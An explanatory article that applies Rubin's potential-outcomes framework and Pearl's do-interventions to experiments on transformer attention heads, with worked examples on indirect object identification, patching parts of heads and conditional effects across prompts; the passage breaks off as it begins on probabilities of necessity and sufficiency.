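# Causal inference for attention heads: potential outcomes, do-interventions and evidence of mechanism

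## Attention heads and the two languages of causal inference

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. To learn how a model arrives at a prediction, researchers often change the output of one head, run the rest of the model as usual and measure how much the prediction shifts.

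Such an experiment is causal. Causal inference, the field that studies the effects of treatments, policies and other changes, has two standard languages for stating its findings. Donald Rubin's framework compares the outcomes that the same unit, such as a patient, would have with and without a treatment. Judea Pearl's framework represents a system as equations and defines an intervention as a change to one of them.

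### What a head reads and writes

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, a channel that does no processing of its own. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel.

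Write x_j for the stream at position j. To produce its output at position i, a head goes through these steps:

1. It computes a value vector for each position, v_j = W_V x_j.
2. It computes attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to one across the positions j. They come from comparing a query vector, W_Q x_i, with a key vector for each position, W_K x_j.
3. It mixes the value vectors according to the weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
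4. It converts the mixture into its output, h_i = W_O r_i, which the layer adds to the stream at position i.

Training fixes the four matrices. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them and the form in which it writes the copy. Researchers usually call these multiplications and additions "reading" and "writing".

Elhage and colleagues developed this account on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. But an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs in larger models too, since this follows from the algebra. A researcher can therefore change one head's output and leave the other heads in the layer alone, but later layers take in the altered stream, so their outputs can change as well. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on single heads, has 12 layers with 12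 heads each, or 144 in all.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix. The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For two candidate answers, the logit difference is the score of the right token minus the score of a chosen wrong one, and it has a simple reading in terms of probabilities:

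logit(right) − logit(wrong) = ln [ p(right) / p(wrong) ]

When the difference between the two tokens' scores is zero, the tokens are equally probable. Anything that raises both scores by the same amount cancels out, which is useful for studying how the model distinguishes between two answers. The difference does not include the scores of any other tokens.

### Mary, John and the drink

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has an obvious next word, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Picking the name that occurs only once solves the task. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference between the two names (here Mary minus John).

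Over 100,000 prompts the mean was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of cases, but its average probability was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures can both be right, because a word such as "the" may outrank both names while Mary still outranks John.

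An experiment on a head usually needs a second prompt for comparison. The sentence above is the clean prompt. For its corrupted counterpart, Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names in place of the original ones, for example:

"When Alice and Peter went to the store, Robert gave a drink to"

The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so the rule does not apply. Neither Mary nor John appears, so the sentence gives no reason to score one above the other. The swap changes both which names are present and whether one of them repeats. Wang and colleagues used prompts of this kind to trace the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Their method is related to mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

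### Why attention weights were not enough

Researchers spent some time observing attention heads before it became common to change them. Attention weights are easy to plot as a heatmap over the words of a text, and for several years researchers commonly assumed that a heavily weighted word had driven the prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field moved from these heatmaps to experiments.

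The best-known challenge is Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs, an older architecture that processes a text word by word in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The agreement was weak. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation with a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. They also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative review, the model gave the same output, 0.01, whether most of the weight was on "waste" or on "was".

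Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the way Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the trained components that compute them and found new weights for each text separately, which leaves a great deal of freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, but the resulting weights were less extreme and carried less information. A simpler classifier using these weights on the film reviews reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with uniform ones. In their view, attention can provide *an* explanation without being *the* explanation, and whether it is good enough depends on whether one wants an account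 that is plausible to people or one that is faithful to the model. They conceded that their results are a reason for caution for anyone looking for the one faithful account in the weights.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. These experiments used LSTMs, so they carry over to transformers only by analogy. A more direct reason for caution with transformer heads is that, as the four steps above show, the weights A_ij only partly determine the output. A head can put 90% of its weight on "Mary" and still write almost nothing to the stream if W_V and W_O shrink what it copies.

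Jain and Wallace were already asking a causal question when they asked whether the prediction would have been different if the attention weights had been different. The dispute was largely about which altered weights make a fair comparison. To answer that kind of question, one has to be fairly precise about what one changes and what one holds fixed.

### Rubin: two outcomes for every patient

Suppose a drug shortens an infection by three days, and a doctor gives it only to the more severe cases. Here are four invented patients.

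| Patient | Days ill without the drug, Y(0) | Days ill with the drug, Y(1) | Drug given? | Days ill observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | no | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | no | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | yes | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | yes | 7 |

In Rubin's framework each patient is a unit and the drug is the treatment, T, with T = 1 for patients who get it and T = 0 for the rest. A patient's potential outcomes are Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The effect of the drug on one patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which here is −3 for every patient. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over patients, so it is also −3.

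Nobody ever sees the full table. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, who trace the approach to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Rubin in 1974, connect what one sees to what one wants to know by an equation that reads, with T for the treatment:

Y = T · Y(1) + (1 − T) · Y(0)

For a treated patient the second term is zero, so the observed outcome is Y(1), and for an untreated patient it is Y(0). We never observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the treatment's effect on that patient can't be observed either. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

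Comparing different patients instead gives a badly misleading answer in this example. The treated patients were ill for 6 days on average and the untreated ones for 5. The drug seems to add a day because the doctor gave it to patients who would have been ill for longer without it. If the doctor had chosen two of the four patients by lot, the difference between the groups would have depended on the draw, but its average over the six possible draws is exactly −3 days.

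Much of this framework concerns when a comparison between groups can stand in for the missing outcomes. Gorbach and colleagues list four conditions. The observed outcome must equal the potential outcome for the treatment received (consistency). One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Every patient must have some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it (positivity). No unmeasured factor may influence both the treatment and the outcome. The doctor's rule violates positivity because no level of severity includes both treated and untreated patients, so even perfect records of severity would not make the comparison valid.

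### Pearl: equations that one can change

Pearl's framework starts from how the values come about. Let U be the severity of the infection, measured as the number of days that a patient would be ill without the drug. Two equations then generate everything in the table:

T = 1 if U ≥ 7, otherwise 0

Y = U − 3T

U is exogenous, meaning its value comes from outside the model. T and Y are endogenous, and each has one structural equation that computes it from other variables. The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation takes it as an input: from U to T, from U to Y, and from T to Y. In the most common version, following the arrows can never lead back to the starting variable.

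An intervention replaces an equation with a constant. Under do(T = 0), T = 0 replaces the doctor's rule for everyone, which removes the arrow from U to T. The equation for Y stays the same. For patient 4, with U = 10, the altered equations give Y = 10 − 3 · 0 = 10, the table's entry for Y(0), which nobody could observe. Under do(T = 1) they give 7, the entry for Y(1).

The same step works in general. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) uses it to define the potential outcome in a structural model. It fixes the exogenous variables at u, replaces the equations of the variables X with the constants x, and solves the model. The resulting value of Y is the potential outcome Y_x(u). Khamseh works through a linear case in *Methods for Causal Inference*, a University of Edinburgh lecture. With T = aU and Y = bT + U, setting T to t gives Y_t(u) = bt + u. The coefficient a does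 not appear because the intervention removed the only equation that contained it. The setting U = u corresponds to Rubin's unit because it fixes everything that distinguishes one patient from another.

Pearl orders causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, and the example gives a different kind of answer on each.

*Association* describes how variables occur together in the data. The difference E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] is 6 − 5, or +1 day.

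*Intervention* concerns what would happen if we set the treatment for everyone. Here, E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)] = 4 − 7 = −3 days.

*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. For example, Patient 4 took the drug and was ill for 7 days, and we want to know how long the illness would have lasted without it. The observed values imply that U was 10, so we set T to 0 and solve again, which gives 10 days. Khamseh points out that the do-notation alone cannot express such a question. An expression like E[Y | do(T = 0), Y = 7] uses Y for both the real outcome and the hypothetical one. Labels on the outcomes distinguish them, as in E[Y(0) | T = 1, Y = 7].

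The top rung requires more information than experiments on groups can provide. Suppose two drugs are tested in large randomised trials, and in both trials half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover. The first drug does nothing, while the second cures every patient who would have stayed ill and prevents recovery in every patient who would have recovered without it. The trial results are identical, but an untreated patient who stayed ill would certainly have recovered with the second drug and certainly not with the first.

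### How far the two languages agree

Pearl holds that the two frameworks are logically equivalent, but others disagree, and Gorbach and colleagues cite authors on both sides. Ibeling and Icard give the most exact answer. A set of potential outcomes can come from a structural model if one can extend the set to cover every possible intervention while obeying two rules. *Composition* requires that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. *Reversibility* requires that if setting Z to z makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes Z equal z, then Y equals y when one sets neither. Rubin's framework does not impose these rules by itself, so it is more general.

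The choice between potential outcomes and graphs is often a matter of convenience. Potential outcomes are enough for a randomised trial, but a graph helps when someone has to decide which variables to adjust for. Gorbach and colleagues describe a study of whether very preterm birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes, which included only mothers without diabetes. A mother's social circumstances may influence both preterm birth and her own diabetes, and her genes may influence both her own diabetes and her child's. Selecting on the mother's diabetes then links circumstances to genes, which creates a non-causal association between preterm birth and the child's diabetes. This problem is visible on a graph but not in a list of potential outcomes.

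Treating the two notations as interchangeable can also lead to mistakes. In *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, De Lara (2023) shows that a structural model and a separately specified set of potential outcomes can fit the same observations but imply different counterfactuals. This cannot happen when one obtains every potential outcome by solving the model's equations, as with the four patients.

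## Writing the model as a causal graph and setting a head's value

A transformer has all the parts of a structural causal model: exogenous inputs, endogenous variables and an equation for each endogenous variable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write that "the compute graph is the causal graph", with the prompt as the exogenous variable and the network's internal vectors and final logits as endogenous variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the standard framing in the field.

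For a given prompt, the model's computation is deterministic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the input as the only exogenous variable, so results vary only with the prompt and the intervention. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network with internal randomness would need extra exogenous variables for the sources of noise. A language model may pick its next word at random, but only after computing the logits, so this randomness doesn't affect the logit difference.

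### The equations of a forward pass

As before, a head multiplies the residual stream x_i that its layer receives at each position i by W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Its output then follows from three equations:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{m≤i} exp(s_im)

h_i = W_O Σ_{j≤i} A_ij v_j

Here s_ij is the attention score before softmax, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The sums stop at i because each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions. This restriction is called causal masking, though "causal" here refers to the order of the text.

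The layer adds the outputs of its 12 heads to the stream, and a feed-forward layer F then adds its own:

y_i = x_i + h_i(1) + … + h_i(12)

x_i(next layer) = y_i + F(y_i)

GPT-2 also adds constants and rescales the stream before each of these steps, which doesn't change which variable depends on which.

The order of the last two equations matters. In GPT-2, F takes y_i as its input, so it depends on the heads in its own layer. In some other transformers, F takes x_i, so there is no arrow from those heads to F. McGrath and colleagues print their equations in this second form, but mention later that feed-forward layers follow attention in their model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. A graph drawn from the printed equations would therefore omit the arrows from the heads to F in the same layer.

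### What do(H = h) changes

Consider the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and one head in the eighth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Let H be the head's output at the last token, "to", a vector of 768 numbers. The intervention do(H = h) replaces the equation for H with the constant h. The forward pass then goes as follows.

1. The first seven layers run as usual, and every value in them is the same as without the intervention.
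2. In layer 8 the other 11 heads also give their usual outputs, since heads in the same layer run in parallel. The chosen head's queries, keys, values and attention weights are unchanged too, but H no longer depends on them. In the graph, the arrows into H have gone.
3. The layer adds h to the stream at "to" in place of the head's usual output.
4. The feed-forward layer of layer 8, and then all 48 heads and four feed-forward layers of layers 9 to 12, apply their usual equations to the altered stream at "to". Any of their outputs there can change.
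5. The model computes the logits from the result.

All earlier positions keep their usual values in every layer, because causal masking rules out arrows from later positions to earlier ones. If the researcher instead sets the head's output at every position, step 4 applies to the whole prompt, and later heads at "to" may receive altered keys and values from "Mary" or "John".

Setting the value of H leaves the equations for the other nodes unchanged, but the values downstream of H are recomputed. A later head may partly compensate for the change, and the measured effect includes that compensation. Holding the later heads at their usual values would be a different intervention that sets many nodes at once.

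The value h can be zero, an average or the head's output on another prompt. McGrath and colleagues write the last case as do(A = a(x′)), where x′ is the other prompt. By the composition rule that Ibeling and Icard state for structural models, setting H to the value it would have had anyway should leave the logits unchanged, which gives a simple test of the code.

### What the researcher does not have to assume

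In ordinary causal inference, researchers spend much of their effort defending a graph that nobody can inspect. McGrath and colleagues call the situation in neural networks "almost the opposite", because the researcher knows the causal model down to the individual parameters, can read every variable at once and can run long chains of interventions quickly.

The researcher already has the graph, so finding an arrow in it adds nothing new. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on individual neurons reveals a link to all downstream neurons, which reproduces the architecture. The experiment adds a measurement of the size of an effect on a particular behaviour.

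The researcher can also replace one equation without changing the others, because overwriting a head's output leaves every other component's weights unchanged. In medicine this is often doubtful, since giving someone a pill may also change their expectations, which may affect their recovery.

The network also has no hidden common cause. The prompt is a common cause of almost any two heads, but the researcher chose it and can hold it fixed.

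*Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should state their assumptions, lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric reflects the property of interest. The number measured under do(H = h) is the output of the model with one equation replaced, so its correctness does not depend on the first two assumptions. They matter when someone uses the number to describe how the intact model works. The third matters as soon as someone chooses a metric, because a logit difference between two names misses any effect on a third word.

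Knowing the whole graph also explains very little. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. Those facts are millions or billions of numbers, and we can't work out what a head is for from the numbers alone.

### Observing a head's value and setting it

Suppose heads A and B both detect whether a name occurs twice, but only B affects the output. Let R = 1 if the prompt repeats a name, which half of the prompts do, and let Y = 1 if the model gives the answer that depends on the repetition. The equations are:

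A = R,  B = R,  Y = B

| Prompt | A, B and Y in an ordinary run | Y under do(A = 1) | Y under do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a name (half of the prompts) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats no name (the other half) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we only record the heads, we find that P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0, so A predicts the answer perfectly. But P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) are both 0.5, so A has no effect on the answer. Conditioning on A = 1 selects the prompts that repeat a name, and B is also active in those prompts. Setting A to 1 keeps all the prompts and leaves B unchanged.

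Recording more prompts would not help, because A and B agree on every prompt. This is the positivity problem from the example of the doctor who gave a drug only to the more severe cases. Now suppose B got its information from A, with the equation B = A. The recorded values would be the same, but do(A = 1) would now produce the answer every time. We can distinguish the two networks only by intervening or by reading their equations.

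The same problem affects probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of the text from a model's internal values. A probe for repeated names would score 100% on head A. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) distinguishes patching, which intervenes on the model's computational graph, from probing, which measures correlations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places the two on separate rungs of Pearl's ladder and adds that interventions support claims about average effects over a set of prompts.

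### Which part of the head to set

"Intervening on a head" can mean several things, because each quantity in the head's equations can serve as a node. For a model with causal masking:

- Setting the query at position i changes how position i distributes its attention, and nothing else in the head.
- Setting the key at position j changes how strongly position j and every later position attend to j. The weights on other positions shift as well, since they have to add up to one.
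- Setting the value vector at j changes what those positions copy from j, but leaves all the attention weights alone.
- Setting the attention pattern fixes the weights, while the head goes on copying values from the current prompt.
- Setting the output at i replaces the combined result at that position.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a head at the last token gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.9, and the value it copies from there would raise the logit difference by 4 at full weight. The other positions add nothing, so the head contributes 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. On a second prompt, the weight on the same position is 0.2, and the value would raise the logit difference by 1 at full weight.

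| Taken from the second prompt | Head's contribution | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | – |
| Attention pattern | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Values | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Output | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 3.4 |

The losses for pattern and values add up to 5.5, more than the 3.4 for the whole output, because the head multiplies the pattern by the values. Reporting these losses as shares of the head's effect would therefore be a mistake.

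Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of dissection in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. Psychologists use "situation model" for the unstated picture of events that a reader builds from a text. The researchers used sentence pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "… wasn't available", in which one late word determines whom the pronoun refers to. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each name there.

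They mainly studied the largest version of ALBERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. It preferred the right name in both sentences for only 31.5% of the 200 pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. They analyzed the model's internals on the pairs it got right both in this form and in a grammatical control. Based on the tests' degrees of freedom, there were 58 such pairs.

For each head, layer and token, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped in the vector from the other sentence of the pair. They did this separately for the head's output, query, key and value, and measured how far the odds of the right name against the wrong one fell. Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect through their output in at least one layer and at one kind of position. The internal parts then suggested different jobs:

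| Head | Part and position with a clear effect | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 11 | Value at the deciding word | Pass its information to other words in the sentence |
| 45 and 53 | Output at the two names | Bring that information to the names |
| 60 | Key at the two names, last layer | Steer attention from the blank to one of the names |

Head 8's effect at the deciding word depended on the values, which are what other positions copied from that word, while head 60's depended on the keys, which helped determine where the blank attended. Swapping whole outputs would not have separated these two effects.

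The control sentences hid the deciding word and kept only a grammatical cue, as in "They tried to call George but ___ weren't". In these sentences, head 8 mainly carried information from the verb directly to the blank. Its role depended on the sentence and the token position, so a single score for "head 8" would have combined two different behaviours. ALBERT also uses the same weights in every layer, so "head 8" is one set of weights but a separate node in each layer.

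The proposed route from the deciding word through other words and the names to the blank is more tentative than the individual effects. The clearest quoted result for head 8 is at layer 10 and for head 45 at layer 8, so the order rests on the heads' profiles over many layers. Swaps at one site also can't show that the next head picked up the information the previous one moved. Yamakoshi and colleagues call the graph preliminary and leave open whether it amounts to a real situation model, since the language model might still rely on associations between particular words.

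### What makes a head attend to a token

An effect through head 60's keys shows that where the head attends matters, but not what in the residual stream makes it attend there. Franco and Crovella (2025) treat the attention itself as the outcome in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, states the problem as a counterfactual. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace of the residual stream, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

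Leaving out the constant √d, the attention score is s_ij = x_iᵀ Ω x_j, with Ω = W_Qᵀ W_K. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k:

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

A term is large when the stream at i projects strongly onto u_k and the stream at j projects strongly onto v_k. The stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so each term can be split further into contributions from those components. Franco and Crovella found that a few directions usually account for most of the score.

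Softmax makes the last step harder because an attention weight depends on the scores of all the competing tokens. Franco and Crovella replaced it with "relative attention", the score for the chosen token minus the average score of the others. This measure is linear, so one can divide it among components, and it is positive whenever the token gets more than an even share of the weight. They used it to trace circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2 2B. They also found signals behind attention sinks, which are tokens that heads weight heavily with little apparent relation to the content.

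*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the linear stand-in let spurious components into the circuits. The newer method removes candidate signals one by one, starting with the most influential, and recomputes the true softmax weight until it falls below a threshold. For indirect object identification, the average graph shrank from 205 nodes to 85 for GPT-2 small and from 688 to 87 for Gemma-2 2B. By this criterion, much of what the 2025 method had traced was unnecessary for the attention it was meant to explain. Even the smaller sets may not be minimal, because the method removes signals one at a time instead of testing every combination.

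This counterfactual is narrower than do(H = h) on an earlier head. It removes one component's contribution from the input to a single later head and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, including anything that intermediate layers computed from that contribution, so one forward pass is enough. The outcome is narrower too. A signal can cause a head's attention even when the head's output hardly affects the answer, so Franco and colleagues tested separately whether removing signals changes task performance, and often found a measurable effect.

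### Heads compared with other units

Nothing in the causal framework says that a node has to be a head. McGrath and colleagues intervened on whole layers, while conceding that this is probably too coarse. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the options, whose main advantages and drawbacks are roughly these:

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
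| Layer | There are few, so even slow methods can cover them all | Each one carries many kinds of information |
| Head | Easy to list, and moves information between tokens | Its output has many dimensions and almost always several functions |
| Neuron | A single number, and the smallest part native to the model | Often responds to unrelated inputs |
| Subspace | Can capture a concept spread over many neurons | Hard to find without a hypothesis, labelled data or a lot of computing |
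| Learned direction | Often corresponds to one recognisable concept | The search space is infinite, and finding one usually means training extra parameters |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers, so testing every head takes little compute. Heads also suit questions about how a name early in a sentence influences a word at the end.

A head may be both too large and too small to be a good variable in the causal graph. It is too large if different directions in its output serve different functions. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, found that the features heads in GPT-2 small use to communicate are very often concentrated in a few singular vectors of the heads' matrices. *Talking Heads*, another study of GPT-2, reports that the model uses a three-dimensional subspace to index the items in a list by position, and has trouble copying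 the right item when many items share that subspace. Intervening on a whole head overwrites such a signal along with everything else in the head's output.

A single head is too small a unit of analysis if it only does its job together with other heads. Nam and colleagues (2025) report in *Causal Head Gating* that a head's role depends on its interactions with other heads. Mueller and colleagues write that removing one head can lead others to compensate.

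The framework is less certain when applied to units finer than heads. A head's output is a variable in the model's own computation, whereas a learned direction depends on the data and training run that produced it. We can still set a direction's value precisely, but whether it was the right variable to single out is a further hypothesis. Yamakoshi and colleagues started with heads and then divided the ones that mattered, which postpones that hypothesis until there is some evidence for it.

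### Setting a value and altering an equation

So far the interventions have replaced an equation with a constant. Geiger and colleagues call these hard interventions and distinguish them from two more general kinds, soft interventions and interventionals. In their example, X is a digit and Y is true when X is greater than 5. A hard intervention could set Y to true regardless of X. A soft intervention gives Y a new equation, for example that Y is true when X is at most 5. An interventional edits the existing equation, for example by negating its output. Here the soft intervention and the interventional produce the same model when applied once, but applying the interventional again restores the original model, while repeating the soft intervention has no further effect.

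Setting a head's output H to a fixed value, do(H = h), is a hard intervention. Replacing the head's attention weights with equal ones is a soft intervention on H, because the output still varies with the prompt through the value vectors. The same operation is a hard intervention on the attention pattern, so whether it counts as hard or soft depends on which node is being described. Patching in an output from another prompt is a hard intervention on H because the patched value is constant within each run, even though it differs between pairs of prompts.

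Scaling a head's output modifies the head's original equation. *Causal Head Gating* learns soft gates for the heads of Meta's Llama 3 models and uses them to classify heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant for a given task. A gate of 0.5 halves whatever the head would normally output on a given prompt.

Geiger and colleagues needed edits that build on a variable's old equation, because hard and soft interventions replace the whole equation and so can't isolate a feature that is spread over many neurons. Setting one direction in a head's output while keeping the rest requires the output that the old equation gives. Such an edit can still behave like a hard intervention on a new variable, the position along that direction, because setting it to 3 and then to 5 is the same as setting it to 5. Gates don't work like this, since halving a head's output twice leaves a quarter of it. Using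 a gate therefore shows the effect of weakening a head by a certain proportion, and do(H = h) is the wrong notation for that effect unless the gate is fully closed.

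## What would have happened to the same prompt: potential outcomes for a head

A prompt has potential outcomes for an attention head, just as a patient has them for a drug. Let Y_x(h) be the logit difference that a fixed model gives on prompt x under do(H = h). Write h_x for the output that the head computes on this prompt by itself, and h′ for the value that replaces it in an ablation. The head's effect on prompt x is then:

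Y_x(h_x) − Y_x(h′)

By the composition rule, the first term is the ordinary logit difference. A positive effect means the head pushes the model towards the right answer on this prompt.

### Running the same prompt twice

Researchers can't return a patient to their pre-treatment state, so they observe only one of the two potential outcomes. But a forward pass leaves a model's weights unchanged, so they can run the same prompt with and without the head ablated and observe both. If the weights, the prompt and any random draws are the same in both runs, the difference between the results is the exact effect of the ablation on that prompt.

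Both outcomes of an input can be observed by running the model twice, once intact and once ablated, because the first run has no influence on the second. Mechanistic Validity's *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a project page on testing claims about circuits, applies the medical problem to models, saying that one never directly observes both outcomes of an input simultaneously. That is true of any single run, but the page's own formula subtracts the ablated logit difference from the intact one for each input, so anyone who uses it has computed both.

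Part of the fundamental problem of causal inference remains in practice. A researcher can run the model with any value h, but can't try them all because there are infinitely many. Someone who has only a transcript from a model they can't access sees just one outcome, like the doctor.

### Can one prompt affect another?

Writing the outcome as Y_x(h) assumes that it depends only on what happens to the head on prompt x. This is the first half of Rubin's stable-unit treatment value assumption, that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Vaccines are the standard counterexample in medicine, since vaccinating one person also protects the neighbours. The second half, that a treatment comes in only one version, fails for "ablation" until someone specifies h′.

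If a model runs one prompt at a time, one prompt can't affect the next. But researchers usually run prompts in batches to save time. In GPT-2, the prompts in a batch share the weights and nothing else, because no equation for one prompt takes a value from another. Batching can still cause trouble in a few ways:

- The replacement value h′ may be an average over the batch. Adding or removing a prompt then changes the treatment that all the others get.
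- Some larger models send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and some implementations limit how many tokens from a batch each expert accepts. Ablating a head on one prompt can redirect its tokens and crowd out another prompt's tokens. This is interference in exactly Rubin's sense.
- Computers round, and the order of a long sum can depend on the size of the batch. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. The resulting change in a logit difference is usually tiny, though it can tip a near tie.

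The last of these doesn't depend on what anyone does to the other prompts, so using identical batches in both runs should remove it. A simple test for interference is to ablate the head on one prompt and check whether the results for the other prompts in the batch change.

### Four prompts and their average

Here are invented results for one head on four prompts. The model answers correctly when the logit difference is positive.

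| Prompt | Logit difference, head intact | Logit difference, head ablated | Effect | Answer without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | wrong |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 | right |

The mean effect is 0.5, but no single prompt has that effect. The head matters a great deal on prompt 1, has no effect on prompts 2 and 3, and works against the right answer on prompt 4. The model's answer changes only on prompt 1.

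Suppose a researcher randomized the treatment, as in a medical trial, by ablating the head on two of the four prompts and comparing their mean outcome with that of the other two. There are six ways to choose the pair, and they give estimates of 1, 2, 1, 0, −1 and 0. These average to the true effect of 0.5, but a single estimate can have the wrong sign. Randomization helps when only one outcome per unit can be observed. Here the researcher can observe both by running every prompt with the head intact and again with it ablated, which gives 0.5 every time.

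The head's behavior on other prompts remains uncertain. If these four were a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of the mean would be about 1.3, so the average over that set could easily be negative. With the same spread of effects, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 630 prompts. Even then, the result would hold only for the kind of prompt in the sample. For example, the indirect object prompts for GPT-2 small came from 15 templates. Filling in more names would let us estimate the average for those templates more precisely, but we would learn little about sentences of a different form.

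### Effects that depend on the type of prompt

Suppose the two names are far apart in prompts 1 and 2 and close together in prompts 3 and 4. The mean effect is then 2 for the first type and −1 for the second. Statisticians call this a conditional average treatment effect:

τ(w) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = w]

Here W is the type of prompt, Y(1) is the outcome with the head intact and Y(0) is the outcome with it ablated. Mechanistic Validity describes a hypothetical head whose average effect is 0.3, but whose effect is 0.9 on syntactically complex inputs and zero on simple ones. Similarly, a head might be critical for making a verb agree with a distant subject but irrelevant when the subject is next to the verb.

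For types that vary continuously, such as the distance between two words, the page recommends a causal forest, a method that divides the inputs into groups with similar effects. In medicine, a causal forest has to estimate effects that nobody can observe, but for a head it only has to describe effects the researcher has already computed. The hard part is choosing the types. In the example, distance clearly separates the two averages, but the effects on prompts 1 and 2 are 4 and 0, so distance leaves most of the variation among long-distance prompts unexplained. Someone who tries enough ways of sorting four prompts will also find one that looks meaningful, so the obvious check is to test the chosen types on new prompts.

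Effects can also cancel between tasks. Mechanistic Validity measures a component's specialisation by dividing its effect on the target task by the sum of its effects on and off that task, and treats ratios above 0.8 as a sign of specialisation. If the off-task effect is a signed average, a head that raises the score by 2 on one unrelated task and lowers it by 2 on another has an off-task effect of zero, and so gets a perfect ratio of 1.

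### Counting necessity and sufficiency

Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are meant to measure how often a head decides the answer, which an average can't show. Let Y(1) now stand for whether the answer is right with the head intact, and Y(0) for whether it is right with the head ablated.

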